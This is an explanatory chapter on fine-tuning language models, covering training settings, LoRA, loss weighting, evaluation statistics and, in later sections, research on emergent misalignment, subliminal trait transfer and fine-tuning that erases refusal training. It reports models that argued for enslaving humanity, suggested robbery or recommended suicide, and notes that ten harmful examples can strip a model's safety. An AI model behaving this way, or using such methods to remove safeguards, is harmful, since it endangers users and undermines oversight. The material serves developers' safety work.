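A single demonstration is a poor guide to how the parameters should change, so the program averages the gradients of a group of examples, or batch, before each update. Larger batches give steadier updates and allow a higher learning rate, but they need more memory and may lead to parameters that work less well on new prompts. A developer without enough memory for a batch of 32 can process four groups of eight and add up the gradients before updating. This gives the same result as one large batch if the program weights the groups correctly when they contain different numbers of tokens.

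SFT batches are usually much smaller than those in pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, was pretrained on batches of 1,024 rows with 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. Its fine-tuning batches had 256 prompts. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, like those in Tülu 3, each batch contained about 128,000 tokens.

The learning rate is probably the most important setting. If it is too high, the model forgets things it learned in pretraining, and if it is too low, the model hardly changes. Rates for SFT are typically between a tenth and a hundredth of those for pretraining. For OLMo 2, the peak rates were 0.0003 for pretraining and 0.00001 for SFT. The Olmo 3 team used 0.00005 to 0.00008 for SFT, partly because packing put more useful tokens into each batch.

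Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero over the first updates, which is called warm-up, because early updates can be erratic. They then lower it gradually, since the last updates only need to make small corrections. To find a good peak rate, they train the model several times with different rates and compare the results. *The Craft of Post-Training* recommends software that searches for good settings with short trial runs, and its author has seen teams waste weeks of computing time on full runs with bad settings. The RLHF Book advises repeating the training with different random seeds, even when the settings are good, to get the best model.

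One pass over all the demonstrations is called an epoch. With more epochs, the model can learn more from the expensive answers, but it also has more chances to memorize them. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model for a customer, it saves a copy after each epoch and keeps the last three, so the customer can return to an earlier copy if the model has started to memorize.

### InstructGPT's settings

Ouyang and colleagues published most of the settings for the SFT models that they compared with InstructGPT:

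| Setting | Models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters | Model with 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 16 | 16 |
| Batch size | 32 | 8 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00000965 | 0.00000503 |
| Learning rates tried | 7 | 5 |
| Updates, estimated from 12,725 prompts | 6,400 | 25,000 |

The learning rate followed a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak, without warm-up. At update s out of S, the rate was

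η_s = η_max × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πs/S))]

Halfway through training, the learning rate was 55% of its peak. The team also used dropout of 0.2, which randomly sets a fifth of certain values inside the model to zero during each training step. This keeps the model from depending too much on any one value, which makes it harder to memorize the training examples.

The team chose the number of epochs by experiment. The validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training, started rising after the first epoch, a standard sign that a model is memorizing its training data. But with more epochs, the models' answers got higher ratings from annotators and higher scores from the reward model. The team therefore used the reward model's scores instead of the loss to choose the final SFT models.

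Both results can be true because the loss and the annotators measure different things. The loss depends on how probable the model finds one particular person's wording, while the annotators judge what the model writes itself. Suppose an annotator began an email with "Hello", and "Hi" would have been just as good. The probabilities below are invented:

| | After 1 epoch | After 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
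| "Hello", which the annotator wrote | 40% | 15% |
| "Hi", which is just as good | 40% | 84% |
| A bad opening, such as "Great question!" | 20% | 1% |
| Loss for this token | 0.92 | 1.90 |

The loss has doubled because the model has become overconfident about the wrong greeting. But the model has improved for the person reading the email, because it now almost never starts badly. If an answer has 20 independent choices like this, the chance of making no bad ones rises from about 1% to 82%.

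This explanation is an inference from how the two measures work, but it fits the data. Most of the requests were open-ended, with many good answers to each, and extra epochs would have made the models follow the annotators' style more consistently. Raters might not have noticed some of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on unfamiliar facts made a model forget facts it had known, which someone judging a poem or a list of ideas would not see.

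Sixteen epochs is not a good default for every dataset. InstructGPT's answers were few and short, so a pass over them was quick. The team started reinforcement learning from separate models instead of the 16-epoch ones. It made these by fine-tuning GPT-3 for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in, because this helped during reinforcement learning.

### Training a small adapter

In a common setup, updating every parameter of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 112 gigabytes of memory. This is eight times as much as running the model takes, because the training program also stores gradients, AdamW's running averages and a more precise copy of the parameters. Processing the training text takes additional memory.

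Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small addition to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, α is a constant, and r is the rank, which is the width of the narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. B starts out filled with zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. The finished addition, called an adapter, is small enough that one server can hold a single copy of the model with many customers' adapters.

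Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which John Schulman wrote with colleagues, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The training data came from Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3, and the ranks ranged from 1 to 512. With a high enough rank for the amount of data, LoRA reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning did. It did worse under three conditions:

- The dataset contained more information than the adapter could store.
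- The batches were large. A higher rank didn't fix this, but both methods worked best with small batches anyway.
- The adapter covered only the model's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. It worked much better on the other large matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times for runs under 100 updates. So someone who copies the learning rate from a full fine-tuning run could easily conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

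Thinking Machines Lab also offers a rough way to tell whether an adapter is large enough. A typical dataset has a loss of about 0.69 per token, which equals one bit, and other researchers have found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter. By this estimate, memorizing LIMA's 750,000 tokens takes about 375,000 parameters, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B already has 3 million. Memorizing the 10 billion tokens of OpenThoughts 3 would take about 5 billion parameters, while a rank-256 adapter on every layer has only 0.7 billion. The estimates overstate how many parameters a model needs, because it can learn from the answers without memorizing all of them.

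LoRA also needs less computation than full fine-tuning. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA with rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr because it doesn't compute the gradient of the large matrix. With N = 4,096, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications at r = 16 and 79% at r = 256, so the saving shrinks as the rank grows.

This evidence is weaker for anyone training an assistant, because the SFT experiments measured loss, and InstructGPT showed that a model with a worse loss can give answers that people prefer. Equal losses make it likely that LoRA's answers are about as good, but a developer should still compare the answers directly. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) were less favorable to LoRA in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, after testing it on programming and mathematics with about 100,000 prompt-answer pairs in one setting and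 20 billion tokens of text in another. The two teams agree that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets. For a few thousand answers written by annotators, LoRA is probably the best method to try first. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original article, explains how to reproduce the results with open tools.

### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Some researchers think that the standard loss pays too much attention to surprising tokens. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed multiplying the loss for each token by the model's current probability for it. They call this dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), and it takes only one changed line of code:

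L_DFT = −Σ_t p_t log p_t, treating the first p_t as a fixed weight

The push on the target's logit then becomes p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. A simpler alternative keeps the standard loss but ignores tokens below some probability, such as 0.2. For the answer about Benedict, the three methods give these pushes:

| Token | Probability | Standard loss | DFT | Ignoring tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
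| I | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| don't | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| know | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| End marker | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |

The end marker goes from the largest push to the smallest, or to none at all.

Wu and colleagues justify the change by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In their comparison, the model writes many answers and receives a reward of 1 only when it reproduces the annotator's answer exactly. SFT makes the same updates on average, except that it also divides each reward by the model's probability p of writing that answer. They argue that this gives far too much weight to answers the model would rarely write. Multiplying by p cancels the division. The comparison overstates the problem, because the gradient on the target token's logit can never exceed 1 under the standard loss, however unlikely the token, but the experiments are still worth taking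 seriously.

The team trained five models on 100,000 math problems with solutions and tested them on five sets of harder problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with standard SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with standard SFT and to 11.0% with DFT. Standard SFT lowered some scores. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 6.7% to 2.5% with standard SFT but rose to 8.6% with DFT. DFT also did better on most of the programming tests. After training, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "let", so the model was apparently no longer learning to copy the exact phrasing of the solutions.

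On factual questions from people's web searches, however, standard SFT did better than DFT. It raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Because DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, a model trained with it will have trouble learning answers that it didn't already consider fairly probable.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, found the same pattern in a larger set of experiments. They measured the average probability that a base model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. Losses that play down unlikely tokens won when this figure was high, and the standard loss won when it was very low:

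| Training data | Average probability before training | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 to 0.81 | One that plays down unlikely tokens |
| Medical reasoning | About 0.50 | No clear difference |
| Puzzles with letters drawn from text characters | About 0.01 | The standard loss |

In mathematics, ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as DFT-style weighting. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 38.2%, compared with 22.7% for the standard loss. Training on the unlikely tokens in these solutions evidently hurt performance more than it helped.

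This gives developers a quick test to run before they choose a loss, but the figure for the whole dataset can hide important exceptions. In the email to the landlord, the base model might assign high probability to nearly every word except "normal wear and tear", where "illegal" was more likely. DFT would then give little weight to "normal wear and tear", the main thing the reviewer's correction was supposed to teach. The standard loss is the safer choice when a developer is paying people to write answers that differ from what the model would write.

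According to *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026), DFT also keeps increasing the probability of the most common next token until that token has nearly all the probability. This does little harm in arithmetic, but it is a problem in open-ended writing such as stories, where the model needs more than one way to continue a sentence.

Researchers have tried many other weights, some of which also depend on how uncertain the model is about the next token. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probability alone can't distinguish a difficult step in the reasoning from a useless token. Li, He and colleagues train a LoRA adapter with the standard loss, then learn small controls that weaken, strengthen or reverse the adapter's effect at each token, depending on what makes the model's predictions more certain. On math tests, this beat DFT by 1.9 to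 6.1 percentage points for three models. The method depends on the model usually being right already, because a model can be certain and wrong.

### Faults and how to find them

Simple mistakes in preparing the data cause many failed runs. The program usually doesn't report an error, and the loss may look normal, so the developer has to recognize the problem from the model's answers.

| Fault | Typical sign | How to check |
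|---|---|---|
| The template in use differs from the one in training | The model rambles, repeats the question or prints stray role names | Compare the exact tokens in training and in use |
| The answers have no end marker, or the mask excludes it | The model answers well, then adds another question or repeats itself | Look at the last token that counts in several examples |
| The mask leaves in the prompt | The model writes more questions as if it were the user | Print only the tokens that count |
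| The mask excludes the answer | The model still behaves like a base model | Print only the tokens that count |
| Packed examples can influence each other | Answers mention details from unrelated conversations | Change one example in a row and see whether the predictions for the next one change |
| The model has memorized answers | It reproduces an annotator's sentences when a similar question needs a different answer | Ask reworded questions and change a detail, such as a name |

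End markers are often missing from training because some programs use the same token for padding and for the end of an answer. If the program masks all the padding, it masks the end markers too. The model then never learns to stop, even though every answer in the dataset looks complete.

A rising validation loss can be a sign of memorizing, but InstructGPT's case shows why a developer shouldn't stop a run for that reason alone. Reading the model's answers during training is more informative. The No Robots exercise in the RLHF Book prints answers to the same prompts every 50 updates, and the book suggests repeating the exercise with learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000005 and 0.00005. A reader can then see at which rate the model first answers and stops cleanly, and at which rate its answers start to look like copies of a template.

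### Who can still fine-tune a model

Customers who want to fine-tune OpenAI's models are running out of time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the schedule for closing its fine-tuning service:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
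| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can start new training |

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The service offers SFT for GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026. It recommends GPT-5.4 nano as a replacement, but customers can't fine-tune that model with SFT.

Microsoft gave customers of its Foundry service more time with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, if they signed up by March 31, 2026. It promised to keep GPT-4o training available until at least the end of September 2026, and plans to shut down the fine-tuned versions on March 31, 2027.

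Anyone with suitable hardware can still fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters are available to download. With LoRA, training takes only slightly more memory than running the model, and nobody can retire the result. OpenAI tests its customers' fine-tuned models in 13 safety categories, such as self-harm and illegal activity, and blocks those that fail too often. But developers who fine-tune open-weight models have to arrange such tests themselves.

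A developer who leaves OpenAI can't take the fine-tuned parameters but can keep the demonstrations. These will work with another model after the developer changes the template, looks for a new learning rate and repeats any checks for unfamiliar facts.

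## Testing the fine-tuned model

After training, a developer needs to check whether the model is better than what they already had, and whether the answers taught it anything unintended. Ordinary tests answer the first question fairly well, but they can easily miss unintended effects, which may appear on topics unrelated to the training. For example, few people testing a car-repair assistant would think to ask it how to make money quickly.

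### Deciding on the test before training

OpenAI advises customers to set up tests before they invest in fine-tuning. The developer should write down which prompts to use, which model to compare against, who will judge the answers, and what result would justify switching to the new model. A developer who decides these things after reading the new model's answers can easily choose criteria that the model happens to meet.

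The simplest source of test prompts is the dataset itself. OpenAI tells customers to set aside some of their demonstrations, with about the same variety of requests and answers as the rest. It is better to set aside all the prompts from some users, as the InstructGPT team did.

The developer needs two sets of held-out prompts, one for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) and one for the final test. Using the same prompts for both makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints are all just as good as the old model, and each is independently compared with the old model 200 times. On average, the best-scoring checkpoint will win about 55% of its comparisons by luck alone.

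One rule for choosing a checkpoint could be to take the one that wins most often among those that make up facts in no more than 5% of answers, and to take the earlier one if two are within the margin of error. A reward model can narrow down the candidates with little human effort. Ouyang and colleagues relied on one for InstructGPT because validation loss was a poor guide to what annotators liked. To check that reward models learn more than the tastes of particular people, they divided their annotators into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the excluded group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Since annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, 69.6% is a respectable score, but people should still judge the final candidates.

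### Comparing answers and counting wins

In a blind comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same prompt in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The developer should compare the fine-tuned model with the original model, giving the original the best prompt they can find. Otherwise, the developer may pay for thousands of demonstrations to get an improvement that a paragraph of instructions would have provided. For InstructGPT, two researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of customers' requests to GPT-3. The team used the text that led GPT-3 to produce the answers the reward model scored highest.

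Suppose the new model wins 120 of 200 comparisons. Its win rate is 60%, and the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The 95% interval for the 60% win rate runs from 53% to 67%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 percentage points, in each direction. The new model is probably better, but perhaps only slightly. Winning 30 of 50 comparisons would also give a 60% win rate, but the interval would run from 46% to 74%, and the new model might well be worse. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side takes about 1,000 comparisons.

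The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the developer used only 20 prompts and sampled ten pairs of answers for each, the uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives, because a model that is good at one of these prompts will tend to win all ten of its comparisons. The developer also needs a rule for ties, such as counting each as half a win.

### How well InstructGPT's demonstrations worked

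Ouyang and colleagues compared each model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they expected to rank somewhere in the middle. From worst to best, the models were GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, the SFT model and the model trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's most quoted results, 85% and 71%, are for the model after reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the effect of the demonstrations alone.

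| Comparison | How often the first model won |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| Reinforcement learning against GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| Reinforcement learning against SFT | 73.4% (± 2) |
| SFT on FLAN's data against SFT on demonstrations | 29.8% (± 2) |
| SFT on T0's data against SFT on demonstrations | 26.8% (± 2) |

The first two rows show how much the final model's win rate depends on its opponent. The win rate fell by 14 points when the opponent was given a prompt that took a couple of hours to find.

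In the second and third rows, the final model beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3. If SFT were better than a good prompt, we would expect the opposite. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. Even so, a developer can't tell from the headline figures how much SFT adds to a good prompt. That requires the direct comparison between the SFT model and prompted GPT-3.

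The team also worried that the test was unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the prompts for early versions of InstructGPT. The team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change much.

Annotators rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the models trained on FLAN's and T0's public datasets above plain GPT-3, about level with prompted GPT-3, and below the SFT model. The team used the reward model to choose checkpoints for all three fine-tuned models, so a worse selection method doesn't explain the difference. Training each model on about a million public examples helped with these customers' requests about as much as a good prompt did, although it might have helped more on the tasks that the datasets covered.

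### Separate checks for instructions, truth and harm

Because a win rate doesn't show why a model won, Ouyang and colleagues also asked annotators specific questions about each answer, such as whether it attempted the right task, kept to explicit length limits, made something up, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The InstructGPT figure, too, is from after reinforcement learning.

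The team asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to guess how someone would use the text. It's easier to judge whether an answer contains violence or insults a protected group.

A model can score well on one of these checks and still be bad. In a test where models continued passages that might lead to toxic text, the SFT model was the least toxic. But annotators liked its continuations least and found that they fit the passages worst. The researchers suspect that it was writing very short or broken text.

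Detecting rare faults takes many more tests than detecting common ones. Most of the other problems that annotators looked for occurred too rarely to show significant differences between models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3%, which would mean thousands of harmful answers a day from a popular assistant.

Some faults appear only if the developer writes prompts to provoke them. When InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained a false assumption. A test set drawn from the same source would also contain few such prompts, so it could miss the fault.

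### How length and style mislead judges

Long answers tend to look thorough, and a judge in a hurry may not check whether the extra sentences are true or useful. An invented breakdown of the 120 wins shows how much this could matter:

| | Comparisons | Wins for the new model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model's answer was longer | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| The new model's answer was shorter | 50 | 15 | 30% |
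| Total | 200 | 120 | 60% |

If the new model had written the longer answer only half the time, with the same win rates in each row, it would have won 50% of comparisons. Most of its apparent advantage could therefore come from writing more, although some questions deserve a long answer. The developer should read some of the pairs, or repeat the test on pairs of answers with similar lengths.

Style can mislead judges. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's math answers even though most of them were wrong, and crowd workers were similarly misled by models that imitated ChatGPT. When a question has a known answer, checking responses against it is better than asking judges which response they prefer.

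Judges that look for harm can also react to the form of an answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small chat models on several datasets, including multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then gave one-letter answers to almost everything, even requests for dangerous help. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled many of these letters unsafe. A single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have mistaken the model's lost ability to write sentences for a safety problem.

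### Narrow faults and broad misbehavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o became malicious in conversations about unrelated subjects after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment, and their work later appeared in Nature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The data didn't mention harming people, but the fine-tuned model argued for enslaving humanity, among other things.

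Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 questions on other topics. When asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

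Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehavior, and the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

The effect also occurs in smaller open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on 5,400 examples of medical, legal or security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the researchers counted only those that were both clearly misaligned and reasonably coherent:

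| Model | Misaligned after good advice | Misaligned after subtly harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.4% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–0.4% | 21–27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.4% | 17–28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25–35% |

The control groups had the same kind of questions and the same training, so fine-tuning on medical or legal subjects alone can't explain the difference.

### Why a narrow fault might spread

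One explanation is that the model learns to play a character. Web text includes many villains, cynics and people who give bad advice as a joke, and a base model learns to imitate all of them. Fine-tuning can reduce the loss on 6,000 bad answers about car repair by making the model more likely to play such a character in general, which may be easier than learning to answer badly on that subject alone. The model would then also express the character's opinions on other subjects, such as money and power.

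Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. They looked for features that had become more active after training on bad answers. The most important one responded strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behavior. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening a single one in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had.

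This is good evidence that such features can cause misbehavior, but it doesn't fully explain why training strengthens them instead of teaching only the narrow fault. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less general damage. They found no strong examples of this. They also describe the misbehavior as uneven, so a developer who asks the model only a few questions could miss it.

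The results also depend on details of the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes experiments that kept the content of the training examples but changed the format of the prompts, for instance by turning them into requests for advice. This change alone could greatly affect how much the models misbehaved. Another objection, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes to Minder and colleagues, is that real training sets are never this narrow, so researchers should mix in ordinary examples.

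Wang and colleagues mixed correct answers with wrong ones, keeping the total at 6,000. Broad misbehavior appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code answers. A competent team would probably notice that many wrong answers. However, the feature associated with bad characters became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, before any problem showed up in the model's responses to the test questions.

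### Does it happen with human-written answers?

So far, nearly all the evidence comes from answers that models wrote. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including thousands of insecure functions from real software and incorrect solutions to math problems. After they excluded models that had become too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Bad human data led to only slightly more misalignment than good human data, and not consistently. It also barely affected the model's feature for bad characters.

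When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human answers, models trained on them were less incoherent and less misaligned. The researchers suspect that human text disrupts GPT-4o because it differs so much from what the model would write. This problem is separate from emergent misalignment, but it is worth watching for when fine-tuning a finished chat model on annotators' answers.

Vetter and colleagues took web documents that strongly activated the features for bad characters, had a model clean them up and add matching prompts, and fine-tuned on the result. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model and setting,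 so the subject matter also affected the rate.

Vetter and colleagues' results don't show that human-written answers are safe, because the human-written examples were web pages with prompts attached rather than answers to users' questions. They can't tell whether the format or the model's phrasing made the crucial difference. A better experiment would have annotators write thousands of subtly harmful answers in the style of an assistant. Until someone tries this, developers have most reason to worry about faulty answers from a model, including any that annotators have secretly copied from a chatbot.

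### Repairing the damage

Training on good answers seems to reverse the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had trained on insecure code on secure code instead, and the misbehavior almost disappeared after 120 examples. Training on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

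*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

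This result comes from one model and doesn't show that OpenAI's repair had the same flaw. But a developer repairing a model should use replacement answers of similar length and then test the model on many subjects. Finding faulty answers before training on them is safer, especially in the data used near the end of training, which Wang and colleagues recommend checking most carefully.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

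A reviewer can recognize bad financial advice, but a model can also pick up traits from data that shows no sign of them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misbehavior passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the team filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations.

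This is called subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues tested whether it also works with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. As a control, they trained a copy on paraphrases from a model given no favorite animal.

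| Teacher's favorite animal | Increase over the control, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The effect was almost as large when the teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them. A student model trained on sentences calling dolphins vicious bullies still came to prefer dolphins by 18.1 points.

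How this works isn't fully clear. Gisler and colleagues cite research on number sequences that traces most of the effect to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Nobody has shown that this explanation also holds for paraphrases. The October 2026 paper *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that students often become more likely to show related traits too, so testing only for the teacher's known trait isn't enough.

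All of these experiments used model-written data. The results are clearest when the teacher and student are copies of the same model, and the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. Distillation from another company's model may therefore carry less risk than rejection sampling, in which the teacher and student are the same model. An annotator who writes an answer without a chatbot has no such connection to the model.

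Filtering the answers more strictly doesn't look promising, since these experiments already used strict filters. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each answer and testing that model directly for bad traits. This takes fairly little work, because one test of a model covers every answer it wrote.

### Losing the habit of refusing

Many developers fine-tune a model that has already learned to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can easily undo that training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then followed almost any harmful instruction. Ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened the safety of the models they tested, though less severely. To measure safety, they gave the models 330 harmful requests in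 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

Dolly's answers came from Databricks employees, so this problem isn't limited to model-written data. Qi and colleagues suggest that it may occur because the model forgets its earlier training, or because thousands of helpful answers teach it to help with everything.

Harmless data can also amplify an existing fault. OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, and this model sometimes recommended suicide to people with everyday problems. In Wang and colleagues' test, about 7% of its answers were misaligned in some way. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written datasets increased that share up to threefold, mostly by making the same kinds of misaligned answers more common.

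Newer tests have given different results on how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, in a study of four models and five datasets that measured safety with 1,840 unsafe requests. They found that safety usually got worse during the first two passes over the data and then improved. After five passes, both of their 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, was less safe on average.

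The difference could come from the length of training, the test questions or the judges. In the same study, a judge that looked for refusals and a judge that looked for harmful content gave different results for the same models. *RefusalGuard* also introduces a remedy, so its researchers had a reason to look for settings where the problem is severe. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only small models, and their averages could hide a bad outcome for a particular dataset.

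RefusalGuard is designed to preserve the internal patterns that lead a model to refuse, and its developers report that it keeps most of the model's safety and math ability. SafeLoRA, an older method, compares the parameters of a chat model with those of its base model to find the direction in which safety training moved them. It then corrects the parts of a new LoRA adapter that depart too far from that direction. Developers can also mix examples of refusals into the training data, although the 13 in LIMA's training data were too few.

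The developer should run the same harmful requests through the original model and every checkpoint, and read some of the answers to make sure they are coherent. A developer who stops after one pass through the training data, to keep the model from memorizing the answers in it, may be stopping when the model is least safe.

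## Long answers, new tasks and forgetting

SFT trains a model on text that people or other models wrote, but in use the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers have blamed this mismatch for errors that accumulate in long answers, and in part for poor results on new tasks and the loss of older abilities.

### How errors pile up

Yann LeCun argues that models should plan their answers, partly on the basis of a short calculation. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, an answer of n tokens has no such mistakes with probability (1 − e)^n. For a 500-token answer with an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

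The calculation assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability at every token, and that the model can't repair them. These assumptions don't fit text very well. Most tokens just complete a word or phrase, while a few, such as the first step of a proof, determine whether the answer will work. A model can also notice a mistake and correct it. But one mistake can make the next more likely, in which case the calculation is too optimistic.

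The theory of imitation learning covers this pessimistic case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step, on average, in the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

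where J is the expected total cost, π is the learner and π* is the expert. Each step costs between 0 and 1.

The square arises because one mistake can lead to others. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, the probability that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, it never recovers, and every later step is wrong too. Adding up tε over all T steps gives about T²ε/2, which is within the bound.

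For a 500-token answer with one mistake per 10,000 tokens, we would expect 0.05 mistakes if each one stayed isolated, but the bound allows 25. In some tasks, the damage really does grow this way. In an example Kääriäinen published in 2006, where a learner predicts each output from the one before it, the same error rate can lead to about 12 mistakes.

### Labeling the learner's own situations

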